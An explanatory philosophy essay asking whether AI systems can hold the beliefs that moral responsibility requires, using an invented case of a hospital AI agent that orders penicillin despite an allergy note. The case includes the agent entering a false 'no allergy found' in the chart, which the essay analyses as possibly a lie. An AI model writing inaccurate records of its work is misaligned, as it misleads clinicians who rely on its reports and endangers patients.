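# Can AI systems hold the beliefs that moral responsibility requires?

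## What do moral responsibility, agency and belief mean?

Someone is morally responsible for an action or its outcome if others may fittingly praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible only if they controlled what they did and were aware, or should have been aware, of what they were doing. Such awareness seems to involve belief. A nurse who gives the wrong drug has beliefs about the drug and the patient, and how we judge her depends on those beliefs. AI systems built on language models, which are programs that produce text, now do work where a human would have to answer for mistakes. Establishing whether these systems have beliefs would not settle whether they can be morally responsible, or vice versa.

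### The penicillin case

This section uses an invented case to define moral responsibility, agency and belief. A hospital uses an AI agent to prepare and place routine drug orders. The agent orders penicillin for a patient with pneumonia, although the records it has processed include a two-year-old note from another clinic documenting the patient's penicillin allergy. It also enters "no allergy found" in the chart. A nurse gives the drug, and the patient goes into shock.

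People may be to blame here. Perhaps the supplier tested the agent badly, the hospital dropped a pharmacist's check to save money, or the doctor on duty signed off a page of orders without reading it. But suppose someone says the agent itself is literally to blame, as a careless junior doctor would be. What would have to be true of the agent for that to be correct?

### Kinds of responsibility

The hospital's agent certainly helped to cause the harm, but that makes it only causally responsible, as a faulty valve can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility with two examples. A young child can bring about an outcome without meeting the general requirements for blame, and an adult can flip a switch and set off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Following Gary Watson, philosophers say that the adult has an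 excuse and that the child is exempt. We still expect due care from someone with an excuse and will blame her next time if she fails to show it, whereas we cannot reasonably demand better behaviour from an exempt being in the first place. People who find it absurd to blame software probably think that it is exempt. If they are right, no discovery about what the agent believed that evening could make it blameworthy.

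A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both, while an infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Whether an AI system is a moral agent is a separate question from whether it is a moral patient.

"Responsible" also has uses that have little to do with blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets aside the virtue we mean when we call a child very responsible, and the role or duty of someone who has "the responsibility" to do something. The hospital's managers might well say that the agent "is responsible for" allergy checks, meaning that the checks are its job.

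Philosophers distinguish three senses of moral responsibility. An action is attributable to an agent when it expresses something about the agent, such as its values or character. An agent is answerable for an action when others can properly ask for its reasons. An agent is accountable when others may blame or sanction it, which raises questions of fairness because blame and sanctions can hurt. Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996, in reply to Susan Wolf, and David Shoemaker later added answerability. In *Responsibility From the Margins*, Shoemaker starts from our mixed feelings about people with conditions such as dementia, psychopathy or severe depression, who seem responsible in some ways and not in others. He concludes that each type of responsibility requires its own set of capacities. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, we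 assess character for attributability, judgement for answerability, and regard for other people for accountability.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) rejected this division, replying to an earlier article by Shoemaker with a defence of a single, unified account of responsibility. The dispute matters for machines because, if there are several kinds of responsibility, we can imagine a system whose actions are attributable to it but which is not accountable for them. The penicillin order might be attributable to the hospital's agent if it came from a settled tendency to pass over old warnings, but not if a corrupted file produced it. The agent would be answerable if, when a doctor asked why it ordered the drug, it could give the considerations on which it in fact acted; a fluent justification composed afterwards would not be enough. It would be accountable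 only if the patient's family could fittingly resent it, or if it could deserve a sanction.

Some philosophers have tied responsibility to the future instead. J. J. C. Smart held in 1961 that to call someone responsible is merely to assume that she would have refrained if she had been given a motive to do so. On such a view, engineers who retrain the agent after the accident come close to holding it responsible. R. Jay Wallace objected that Smart's account leaves out the attitude central to blame, a backward-looking attitude towards the individual who did wrong. P. F. Strawson had already described a different stance, in which we regard a being that we don't consider open to blame as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Retraining the hospital's agent would make sense on either stance, so we can't infer from its makers'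 decision to correct it whether it was to blame.

### Control and awareness

Under the control condition, an agent is responsible for an action only if they had the right kind of control over it, which force or hypnosis can take away. On an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, this control depends on reasons-responsiveness, meaning that the process behind the action lets the agent recognise reasons for and against it and act differently when those reasons change.

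The epistemic condition requires that the agent was aware, or should have been aware, of what it was doing and why it mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats this condition as necessary for responsibility, and as sufficient when combined with control.

This traditional picture has critics. Some think the control condition makes a separate epistemic condition superfluous, and others think responsibility requires no epistemic condition at all. In *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Montminy (2021) argues that both groups are wrong. If the second group were right, the hospital's agent could be to blame regardless of what it was aware of, and its beliefs would matter far less than most of the debate about AI and responsibility assumes.

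### What a belief is

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, and it guides inference and action. Several related things are easy to confuse with belief, and the penicillin case includes most of them.

Storing information is not enough for belief. The hospital's database contains the sentence about the allergy, as a sheet of paper might, but neither the database nor the paper believes it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, draw a similar distinction within language models. A pattern of activity in a model may carry information about some feature of the world without helping to produce the output. They report that theories of representation have converged on also requiring the system to use the information, so that altering the pattern would change its behaviour in an intelligible way. Representing something is still less than believing it, but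 belief also takes more than carrying information. The hospital's agent processed the note and so received the information, but that does not show that it took the note to be true.

Imagining something differs from believing it, even when the content is exactly the same, because the two lead people to act and reason differently. A nurse in an emergency drill may vividly picture her patient in shock, but she won't call the resuscitation team or conclude that the patient is in danger, as she would if she believed it. Language models write fiction and play characters on request, so a sentence in their output may not express a belief, just as an actor's line on stage doesn't.

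Both people and machines can also assert things they do not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* considers people who voice their group's creed because they would lose their place in the group if they dissented. They may not believe what they say, in which case they are not ignorant of the truth and cannot plead ignorance. The line "no allergy found" has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have believed that there was no allergy and sincerely reported this. It may have believed that there was one and written the opposite, which begins to look like a lie. Or it may have had no belief on the matter and used the words because entries of that sort commonly end that way. The chart looks the same in all three cases, but for a human doctor the difference could determine whether the entry was an honest mistake or a crime.

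Knowledge requires more than belief, since what a person knows must be true and she must have good enough grounds for it. Blame does not seem to require knowledge. In a case of Gideon Rosen's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, a man named Dorfman poisons his wife with what he believes is arsenic. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he had no good reason to trust the label. It is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman did not know what he was giving her, because his belief, though true, rested on bad evidence. Yet he is exactly as blameworthy as if he had known. Showing that the hospital's agent lacked knowledge would therefore not be enough to clear it of blame, which is why the argument about AI systems focuses on belief.

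### Rational belief

We may call someone's beliefs rational because they fit together at a given moment (coherence) or because the person changes them properly as evidence arrives (revision).

Degrees of belief make the difference plain. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and coherence requires among other things that a person's credence in a claim and her credence in its denial add up to 1. Suppose the hospital's agent starts with a credence of 0.1 that the patient is allergic to penicillin and 0.9 that she is not. So far it is coherent. It then processes a note of a kind that appears in the files of 90 in every 100 allergic patients and 1 in every 100 others. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the new credence in an allergy:

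(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91

An agent whose credence stayed at 0.1 after processing the note would have failed to revise it, though its credences would still add up to 1. A different agent might fail at coherence by registering the allergy in one part of its workings and the absence of any allergy in another. Either failure could explain the order.

Revision also involves a little more than changing the number. Millière and Buckner describe demanding accounts of reasoning that require a subject to change her mind on the basis of other attitudes she holds as reasons, and to appreciate that those reasons support the change. Other philosophers reject such accounts as over-intellectual because they would rule out much unconscious reasoning and perhaps all animal reasoning.

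### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple calculations. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, the model might give the highest probability to "be". To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each position draw on the other tokens, weighted by their relevance, so a note many pages back can affect the next word. The chart entry "No allergy found" was generated in this way.

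The weights come from training. In pre-training, developers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, first on chosen examples of prompts and good responses and then on human rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The most advanced models are then trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from pre-training that such a system only predicts tokens. They argue that the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does.

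By itself, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent, in the industry's sense, when developers connect it to tools, databases and memory, and run it in a loop. The hospital's software gives the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model writes a request to search the patient's records, and the software runs the search and adds the results, including the clinic's note, to the model's input. The model then writes an order for penicillin, the software sends it to the pharmacy, and the loop repeats until the model writes its closing report. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so anything about this patient that the agent carries from one step to the next must be stored in the model's input or in a separate memory store.

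Whether this is agency in the philosophical sense depends on the definition. Patrick Butlin's definition, as Millière and Buckner present it, requires that a system can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, and they think that many agents built on language models arguably qualify. AI systems are much further from moral agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program that has learned to play the Atari game *Space Invaders*. The program adjusts its moves flexibly in pursuit of a goal, which looks like control, and it selects them using information about which moves are available and which will work, which looks like awareness. Yet nobody would seriously praise it for saving the Earth's cities in the game. Either control and awareness require more than they first appear to, or responsibility requires something besides them. The entry's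 candidates for what is missing include long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness and some control over one's own aims.

Anyone who blames the hospital's agent must therefore answer three questions. Does it have beliefs, or only belief-like states that play some of the same roles? If it has beliefs, are they the right kind, about the patient and the danger to her? And if they are, are they enough for responsibility, or could a system believe that penicillin would harm this patient, order it anyway, and still not deserve blame, just as the game-playing program doesn't deserve praise?

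## What must an agent believe to be blameworthy?

If the hospital's agent has beliefs, whether it deserves blame for the penicillin order depends on which beliefs it has and which ones the epistemic condition requires. Philosophers have debated this condition with human wrongdoers in mind. They disagree about what a blameworthy person must be aware of and how she must be aware of it, and some deny that she must be aware of anything. An AI system could meet the condition on one of these views and fail to meet it on another.

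### What the agent must be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the condition with John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. This starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Whether John is to blame may depend on whether he is aware of his action, its consequences, its moral significance and his alternatives.

He must be aware of his action under a description that matters. If John takes the button for a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill with someone on it. The hospital's agent placed a routine order, and it also ordered penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. A belief that it was placing a routine order would not be enough for blame. (Either belief would also require the agent to represent an action as its own, which is a form of self-representation.)

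Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the consequences. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think that John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, or something just as specific. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, describes a case in which this difference affects how much blame a person deserves. Alan hears that Bill has a peanut allergy and slips peanut butter into his sandwich, hoping to see his face swell up. Bill ends up in hospital. Alan is to blame, but less than if he had known that the allergy could kill Bill. Similarly, the hospital's agent would be less blameworthy if it believed only that penicillin might give the patient a rash than if it believed that the drug might kill her.

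An agent can be aware of an action's moral significance in two ways. If John believes that what he is doing is wrong, he has what philosophers call *de dicto* awareness. If he believes that it will hurt Mary for no good reason, which is what makes it wrong, he has *de re* awareness, even if he never thinks of it as wrong. The hospital's agent would have *de re* awareness if it believed that its order would endanger the patient. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen require *de dicto* awareness for blame, while Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert accept *de re* awareness.

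Neil Levy holds that people are blameworthy only if they believed they had alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carolina Sartorio disagrees because of cases like that of Jones, who shoots Smith for his own reasons, such as revenge, after discovering that a neuroscientist would make him shoot if he wavered. Jones believes he has no alternative, but Sartorio thinks he may still be to blame if this belief plays no part in his decision. The hospital's agent would also meet Levy's condition if it had another antibiotic on its list and registered that it could order that drug.

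### What kind of belief it must have

The case of Dorfman, who poisoned his wife with arsenic from a chemist too unreliable for him to know what he had bought, shows that blame does not require knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what it does require. Some ask for a reasonable or justified belief, which might excuse Dorfman. Others, including Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji, think the belief need not be true, because a person is culpable if she acts against what she believes morality requires. On their view, an agent that wrongly believed a patient was allergic to penicillin, judged it wrong to give her the drug and ordered it anyway could be blameworthy even though the drug helped her.

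A credence short of full belief may also be enough. Alexander Guerrero defends a principle he calls "Don't Know Don't Kill": if someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. If we extend this idea from moral status to ordinary danger, a credence of 0.1 that the patient is allergic might make the hospital's agent blameworthy for ordering the drug without asking anyone, since asking takes little effort and the danger is serious.

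A belief is occurrent when a person is consciously thinking it, and dispositional when she isn't but would do so under suitable conditions. Zimmerman argues that blameworthiness requires occurrent belief, because a person can neither intend to heed nor intend to ignore a belief that is not occurrent, so it plays no role in the reason for which she acts. Rik Peels replies that people act on dispositional beliefs all the time. Someone who goes to the park may be consciously thinking only that she needs a break, but her reasons can also include her beliefs that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there. Requiring occurrent belief would also excuse a babysitter who forgets that a child is allergic to a food and feeds it to him. It would even allow people to escape blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing.

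The distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief is hard to apply to language models. The hospital's agent may have learned in training that penicillin is dangerous to people who are allergic to it. The clinic's note is in its input, and the agent may or may not mention the allergy in the intermediate steps it writes before placing the order. A sentence in those steps seems closest to an occurrent thought, but if occurrent beliefs must be conscious, it is one only if the system is conscious. Dispositional belief requires less. If the agent would have answered "penicillin" and chosen another drug had a doctor asked about allergies just before it placed the order, it had at least a belief-like state about the allergy, even if nothing it wrote that evening mentioned one.

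### The regress argument

We normally blame careless people for what they do in ignorance, because we think they should have known better. Zimmerman argued in 1997, and Rosen in 2004, that we are rarely entitled to blame them. Their argument is easiest to follow if a human doctor, rather than the hospital's agent, orders penicillin. He doesn't know about the allergy because he never opened the other clinic's note.

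1. Ignorance excuses a person unless it is culpable. The doctor did not know that he was endangering the patient, so he is blameworthy for the order only if he is blameworthy for not knowing.
2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe. If the doctor is to blame for his ignorance, this must be because of something he did or failed to do earlier, such as leaving the note unopened. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act".
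3. Blame for a benighting act requires awareness, as blame for any other act does. The doctor must have been aware that it was wrong to leave the note unopened. If he wasn't, he is to blame for leaving it only if that ignorance was culpable too, and we have to look for a still earlier benighting act.
4. The search can end only with an act that he performed while consciously believing that, all things considered, he ought not to perform it. Philosophers call such acts akratic.
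5. Few harms done in ignorance go back to an akratic act, so few people are blameworthy for them.

Zimmerman and Levy stress how rare akratic acts are, in which someone does what he believes at the time he shouldn't. Rosen is more sceptical and argues that even when someone has acted akratically, we can't be confident that he has. Miller gives the example of a person who believes that he shouldn't lie to his partner but persuades himself, as the moment arrives, that this particular lie is harmless. He looks akratic from the outside, but by the time he lies he no longer believes that he shouldn't. Zimmerman and Rosen also apply the argument to people who know all the facts but don't realise that they are doing wrong. They think someone has an excuse if his upbringing left him with terrible moral beliefs and he never knowingly passed up a chance to correct them.

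By this standard, an AI system would be blameworthy only if it had at some point acted against its own conscious judgement about what it ought to do. Suppose the intermediate steps of the hospital's agent included the sentence "I should open the outside records, but I will skip them". That would be akrasia only if the sentence expressed a belief that the agent still held as it acted, and Rosen's doubts about other minds apply here at least as strongly. The agent also has a shorter past to search than the doctor does, because unless it has a memory store, we can trace its own earlier acts back only to the start of the job. If it tends to overlook old notes, the cause is probably its training, which its developers chose, so the regress would soon lead from the agent to them.

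Most philosophers think the argument proves too much, but they reject different steps of it. The mildest replies keep the requirement of awareness but make it easier to meet. Philip Robichaud points out that a driver may believe it would be good to check his brake lights without believing that he is obliged to. Robichaud thinks the driver can be to blame if he doesn't check and causes an accident. For the hospital's agent, a belief that outside records sometimes mention allergies could be enough. William FitzPatrick thinks people can be culpable for their ignorance even if they never knowingly neglected anything. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who considers his methods permissible. Mr Potter is to blame for this mistake if arrogance, laziness or dogmatism kept him from learning better. To be blameworthy in this way, an AI system would need intellectual vices. A habit of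 stopping at the first search result resembles laziness, but we can call it a vice only if we could reasonably have expected the agent to go on searching.

### Could and should have known

On capacity views, people can be directly to blame for what they do in complete ignorance, even if they were not at fault earlier. George Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog Sheba in the van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. The errand has never taken long, but this time a dispute about the children's behaviour keeps her there for hours. She forgets about Sheba and returns to find her unconscious. Alessandra was not indifferent to Sheba, and leaving the dog for a few minutes was hardly wrong. Yet many people would blame Alessandra, because she could and should have remembered. This is true only if she had the capacity to remember and a fair opportunity to use it, and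 if she ought to have remembered under some norm.

Defenders of these views disagree about how to tell whether someone had the capacity. Sher asks whether she would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations. Randolph Clarke and Fernando Rudy-Hiller ask whether she has remembered on similar occasions before, although she may have lost the capacity since then.

The hospital's agent might pass Sher's test. Engineers can run the same system on the same file a hundred times, perhaps with the note reworded or moved, and count how often it registers the allergy. If it does so 97 times, it apparently had the capacity to register the allergy on the evening when it failed, and it had the opportunity because the note was in its input. So on a capacity view, we could blame the agent even if it had no belief about the allergy when it placed the order.

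A smoke alarm would pass the same test, since it also has a capacity that it sometimes fails to exercise. Angela Smith has objected to Sher that if people are responsible for a failure simply because it originates in their psychology, moral responsibility may reduce to causal responsibility, and the objection is even more pressing for machines. Defenders can reply that the norm excludes the smoke alarm. On their view, people ought to be aware of certain things because they need that awareness to fulfil their moral obligations, and a smoke alarm has no moral obligations. But then the agent qualifies only if it has moral obligations, and running it a hundred times won't show whether it does.

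Levy objects that we often can't control whether we notice or remember something, so expecting a person to do so means expecting her to avoid wrongdoing by chance. This can be literally true of a language model, since chance plays a part in the choice of each token. An unlucky draw may be the only difference between the run in which the agent missed the allergy and the 97 in which it didn't. Rudy-Hiller has since revised his view in response to worries like Levy's, and now thinks that people must also be aware of the risk that they will fail to notice something and know how to avoid it. On this view, the hospital's agent would need some belief after all, for instance that it tends to miss notes buried in long files, and it would have to know that a second search would help.

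### Ill will and moral ignorance

On quality-of-will views, a person is blameworthy if her action shows ill will or a lack of concern for others, whether or not she thinks it wrong. Nomy Arpaly argues for the corresponding view of praise using the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps the slave Jim escape while believing that it is wrong to "steal" him. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he could not say so himself.

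The view's most controversial consequences concern moral ignorance. Miller contrasts two bookkeepers. One works for a shipping company that is a front for human trafficking, but he has seen no sign of this. He is ignorant of a fact, and most philosophers would excuse him. The other keeps accounts for a slave trader in ancient Greece. He knows what the business is but believes, like everyone around him, that slavery is permissible. Rosen would excuse him too, provided that his moral ignorance is not his fault. Harman thinks he is to blame both for his belief and for acting on it, because someone who knows what slavery does to people and still sees nothing wrong with it cares too little about them. Talbert goes further, holding that the bookkeeper's actions can express contempt for the slaves even if his moral ignorance is blameless.

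Talbert does accept factual ignorance as an excuse. If plants suffered when people walked on them, someone who didn't know this would not show contempt for plants by walking across a lawn, but someone who knew and did it anyway would be treating their suffering as if it didn't matter. On Talbert's view, the hospital's agent would likewise have an excuse if it had no belief that the patient was in danger. But if it believed that the penicillin might kill her and ordered it anyway, never having learned that killing patients is wrong would not excuse it. An AI system therefore needs fewer beliefs on Harman's and Talbert's views than on Rosen's, because beliefs about the harm are enough.

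But its order would also have to manifest an attitude to the patient, such as indifference or a judgement that her life doesn't matter. A mere lack of concern isn't enough, because a stone has no concern for anyone and we don't call it callous. Miller notes that the quality-of-will principle may have to require a general capacity to recognise reasons, because otherwise animals and very young children would often be blameworthy. An AI system would presumably need this capacity too.

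Miller's main objection concerns fairness. He imagines four people who believe that some human beings are fit for slavery. The first grew up in an egalitarian society and deliberately cultivated his hatred. The second absorbed the belief from a culture in which nobody questioned it. The third has the belief because someone secretly altered his brain, and the fourth came into existence a moment ago already holding it. If only quality of will matters, all four are equally blameworthy for their belief, which seems unfair to all but the first. A language model seems more like the third and fourth than the first, because its developers shaped its dispositions by adjusting its weights. Quality-of-will theorists usually reply that a person's history matters little, and anyone who accepts this reply can't excuse a language model because of how it was trained.

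Miller combines the two approaches. He holds that a person is blameworthy only if we could reasonably have expected her to avoid the wrong, and that the quality of her will then affects how blameworthy she is. Suppose two doctors prescribe a drug without checking the patient's chart. One is aware that this could kill the patient, while the other considers only the risk of a rash. If the patient ends up in hospital, both doctors may be to blame, but the first is more blameworthy.

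### Beckers's formal definition

Computer scientists have tried to make these conditions precise enough to apply to machines. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, defines responsibility for an outcome by means of a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations stating how some of them depend on others. The following model of the penicillin case has five variables, each with the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

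- A: the agent orders penicillin (if A = 0, it orders another antibiotic).
- G: the nurse gives penicillin (if G = 0, she gives the other antibiotic).
- P: penicillin would send this patient into shock.
- R: the other antibiotic would send her into shock.
- S: the patient goes into shock.

The nurse gives whatever the agent orders, and the patient goes into shock if the drug she receives is one that would have this effect on her:

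G = A

S = (G and P) or (not G and R)

In the actual case the agent orders penicillin, and we can suppose that the other drug would have been safe. So A, G, P and S are 1 and R is 0.

Beckers's causal condition requires that the action caused the outcome. He starts from the legal scholar Richard Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. The dose of penicillin and the patient's sensitivity to it together guarantee the shock, whatever the values of the other variables, but her sensitivity alone does not, so the dose is a cause of the shock. Since the order guarantees the dose, the order causes the shock through the dose.

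Beckers adds that at least one alternative action would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it. Without this condition, Wright's account sometimes counts too many things as causes. Suppose two assassins target a victim, and the slower one will hit him only if the faster one doesn't. If the faster one holds her fire and the slower one kills the victim, Wright's account implies that the faster one caused the death by holding her fire. Beckers's condition avoids this result. The penicillin order still counts as a cause, because the patient would not have gone into shock if the agent had ordered the other antibiotic.

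The epistemic condition uses the agent's subjective probabilities just before it acts, written Pr. The agent meets the condition if there was an alternative action for which one of these holds:

- Pr(outcome, given the actual action) > Pr(outcome, given the alternative).
- These two probabilities are equal, but Pr(the actual action causes the outcome) > Pr(the alternative causes the outcome).

The second clause deals with cases like a firing squad of ten, each of whom is sure that the others will shoot. None of them believes that not shooting would make the prisoner's death less likely, but each could have avoided being one of its causes. Without the clause, nobody would be responsible for the death, a result Beckers finds unacceptable.

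Now take two versions of the hospital's agent. One has taken the clinic's note into account and has a credence of 0.91 that the patient is allergic. The other has ignored the note and still has its original credence of 0.1. Suppose that both assume, correctly, that penicillin sends 10 in every 100 allergic patients into shock and nobody else, and that the other antibiotic does this to 2 in every 100 patients. The agent that used the note gets

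Pr(shock, given penicillin) = 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091, compared with 0.02 for the other drug.

It chose the action that it took to be more dangerous, so it is responsible. The agent that ignored the note gets

Pr(shock, given penicillin) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the other drug.

The agent is not responsible for the shock, because it chose the drug it believed was safer. It is excused because it overlooked the note.

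A low credence does not always prevent an agent from being responsible. If the other antibiotic carried no risk of shock, the second agent would be responsible too, since 0.01 is more than 0. The definition has no threshold below which a risk is too small to count, but Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. This degree is the difference in the probability of the outcome plus a weighted difference in the probability of causing it. For the agent that used the note, both differences are 0.071, so its degree of responsibility is 0.071 + 0.071α, where α is the weight on causing the outcome.

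Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a measure of blameworthiness that also compares the probability of the outcome under different actions. They reduce it when the better action would have been costly. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame him for Tom's death. When the better action costs more than the actual one, their formula, in simplified form, is

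blameworthiness = (increase in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the better action) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. If both drugs are equally easy to order, the agent that used the note has a blameworthiness of 0.071. If ordering the other antibiotic had an extra cost of 2 and we set N at 10, the figure would fall to 0.071 × 0.8, or about 0.057.

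Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can judge the agent that ignored the note differently from Beckers. They describe a doctor who honestly believes that a medicine is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings, and they would judge him by the probabilities that he should have had. Judged this way, the agent's blameworthiness is also 0.071 if we use the 0.91 probability that the note supported, but it would be 0 if we used the agent's own credence of 0.1. Beckers's definition resembles the views that require actual awareness, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of the lazy doctor resembles capacity views. But they let the person applying their definition choose whichever probabilities seem most appropriate, so the definition does not determine when an agent should have known better.

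### What the probabilities take for granted

Beckers wants his definition of responsibility to apply to current AI systems, so he assumes very little about agency. He counts a system as controlling an action whenever the action results from its program running correctly, a much weaker condition than reasons-responsiveness. He also treats responsibility for an outcome as necessary for blame but not sufficient, since blame depends on further matters, such as whether the outcome was good or bad. His definition therefore covers beliefs about consequences and alternatives but does not require awareness of moral significance. If Beckers is right, the agent with a credence of 0.91 meets one of the preconditions for blame.

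Even this modest result depends on treating numbers as the agent's beliefs. A hospital could build a spreadsheet that calculates the risk of shock from each antibiotic and, because of a faulty formula, orders the more dangerous one. If we call the figures in its cells subjective probabilities, the spreadsheet meets Beckers's conditions, but few people would conclude that it believed the patient was in danger. We can use the definition to work out what follows if a system has credences of a certain size, but we need some other reason to think it has credences at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume still more, because their account of costs and intentions also requires a utility function representing the agent's preferences.

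Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, suggests that a court may find it easier to establish an algorithm's beliefs than a person's, because it can observe the algorithm's estimate of how likely a result was but can't look inside a defendant's head. He adds that some algorithms may make no such estimate. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions work well, and it need not explicitly predict what any of them will cause. Such systems have played a variety of games at superhuman levels. If one of them ordered the penicillin, there might be no probability of shock to put into Beckers's formula.

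A language model has several numbers that might be its credence. It assigns a probability to the word "no" at the start of "no allergy found", but that probability is about the next word in a chart, and we would have to establish its connection with the patient. The model will also give a figure if someone asks how likely an allergy is, and we could try to infer another from its choices between drugs. If the model told a doctor that the probability of an allergy was 0.91 but ordered drugs as if it were 0.1, Beckers's definition would make it responsible on one figure and not on the other. The definition requires a single coherent probability distribution, so anyone who applies it must first decide which figure, if either, represents the agent's belief.

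## Must a system be rational to count as an agent with beliefs?

When a model's answers and choices suggest different credences, it may have neither. Some philosophers accept the rationality constraint, which says that a system has beliefs only if its states are largely rational. They would say that a system whose answers and choices conflict often enough has no beliefs. On the standard account, action requires beliefs, so such a system doesn't act either. The hospital's agent would then have contributed to the patient's shock only in the way a faulty valve might, and we wouldn't need to ask whether it had an excuse.

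### Acting for a reason

The standard account of acting for a reason comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes are favourable attitudes, and they include desires, moral views, social conventions and passing whims. The attitude and the belief together are her reason, and they explain the action because they cause it. Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons couldn't be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of this debate, Davidson did the most to overturn that view.

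In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, which turns on a light and, unknown to him, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. He turned on the light intentionally, because he wanted to and believed that flipping the switch would do it. He alerted the prowler unintentionally, but this was still his action, because the same event was intentional under another description. Every action must be intentional under some description, so an agent needs at least one belief about what it is doing to act.

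If the hospital's agent had a pro attitude towards treating pneumonia and believed that ordering penicillin would treat it, then placing the order was an action, and endangering the patient was something the agent did unintentionally. The belief need not be true. Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" hoping to reach England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. His false belief that it was going to England explains why he boarded, just as a true belief would have.

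The agent must act on its reason, not merely have the reason and do what it recommends. A driver who raises his arm before a turn has a reason to signal, but he may be waving to a friend. Similarly, the fact that penicillin is a standard treatment for pneumonia was the hospital agent's reason for the order only if a belief in that fact helped to produce the order.

Even a reason that causes the action may do so in the wrong way. Davidson discusses a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted his victim dead and caused the death, yet we hesitate to say that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that events must unfold roughly as the agent planned. Davidson thought this might deal with the pigs, but not with cases in which things go wrong inside the agent. He imagines a climber who wants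 to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out how a reason must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

Something like the climber's case could easily occur in a language model. The clinic's note about the allergy contains the word "penicillin", and a word that appears in a model's input may become more likely to appear in its output. If this is why the agent ordered penicillin, its representation of the allergy would have caused the order, and someone inspecting its workings might find a clear causal path from one to the other. But the allergy would not have been its reason for the order, and the causal path wouldn't show that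 it knowingly endangered the patient.

In the same tradition, List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an intentional agent as an entity with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both in pursuit of its goals. On this definition, an agent must have beliefs but need not be morally responsible for anything.

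### Davidson on interpretation

Davidson's account of action already requires a little rationality, because the agent's own beliefs and desires must give some reason for the action. He also argued that having beliefs requires rationality, based on how we find out what other people believe.

In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, Davidson imagines someone who sincerely says that pollux is a dread disease and that castor cures it. If we accept that she believes this, we will also take her to believe that at least one disease is curable. We must also assume that she has many true beliefs about what diseases are, since otherwise we would have no reason to think her belief was about a disease. If she then seemed to say that castor cures nothing, we would wonder whether we had misunderstood her words. An interpreter can make sense of an occasional contradiction only because most of the speaker's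 beliefs cohere.

Philosophers call this policy the principle of charity. Davidson later divided it into two principles, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The principle of correspondence is to treat a speaker's beliefs as largely true by our own standards, and the principle of coherence is to treat her as largely rational. Neither has anything to do with being generous about people's motives. Davidson thinks we can't correctly identify anyone's beliefs without these principles.

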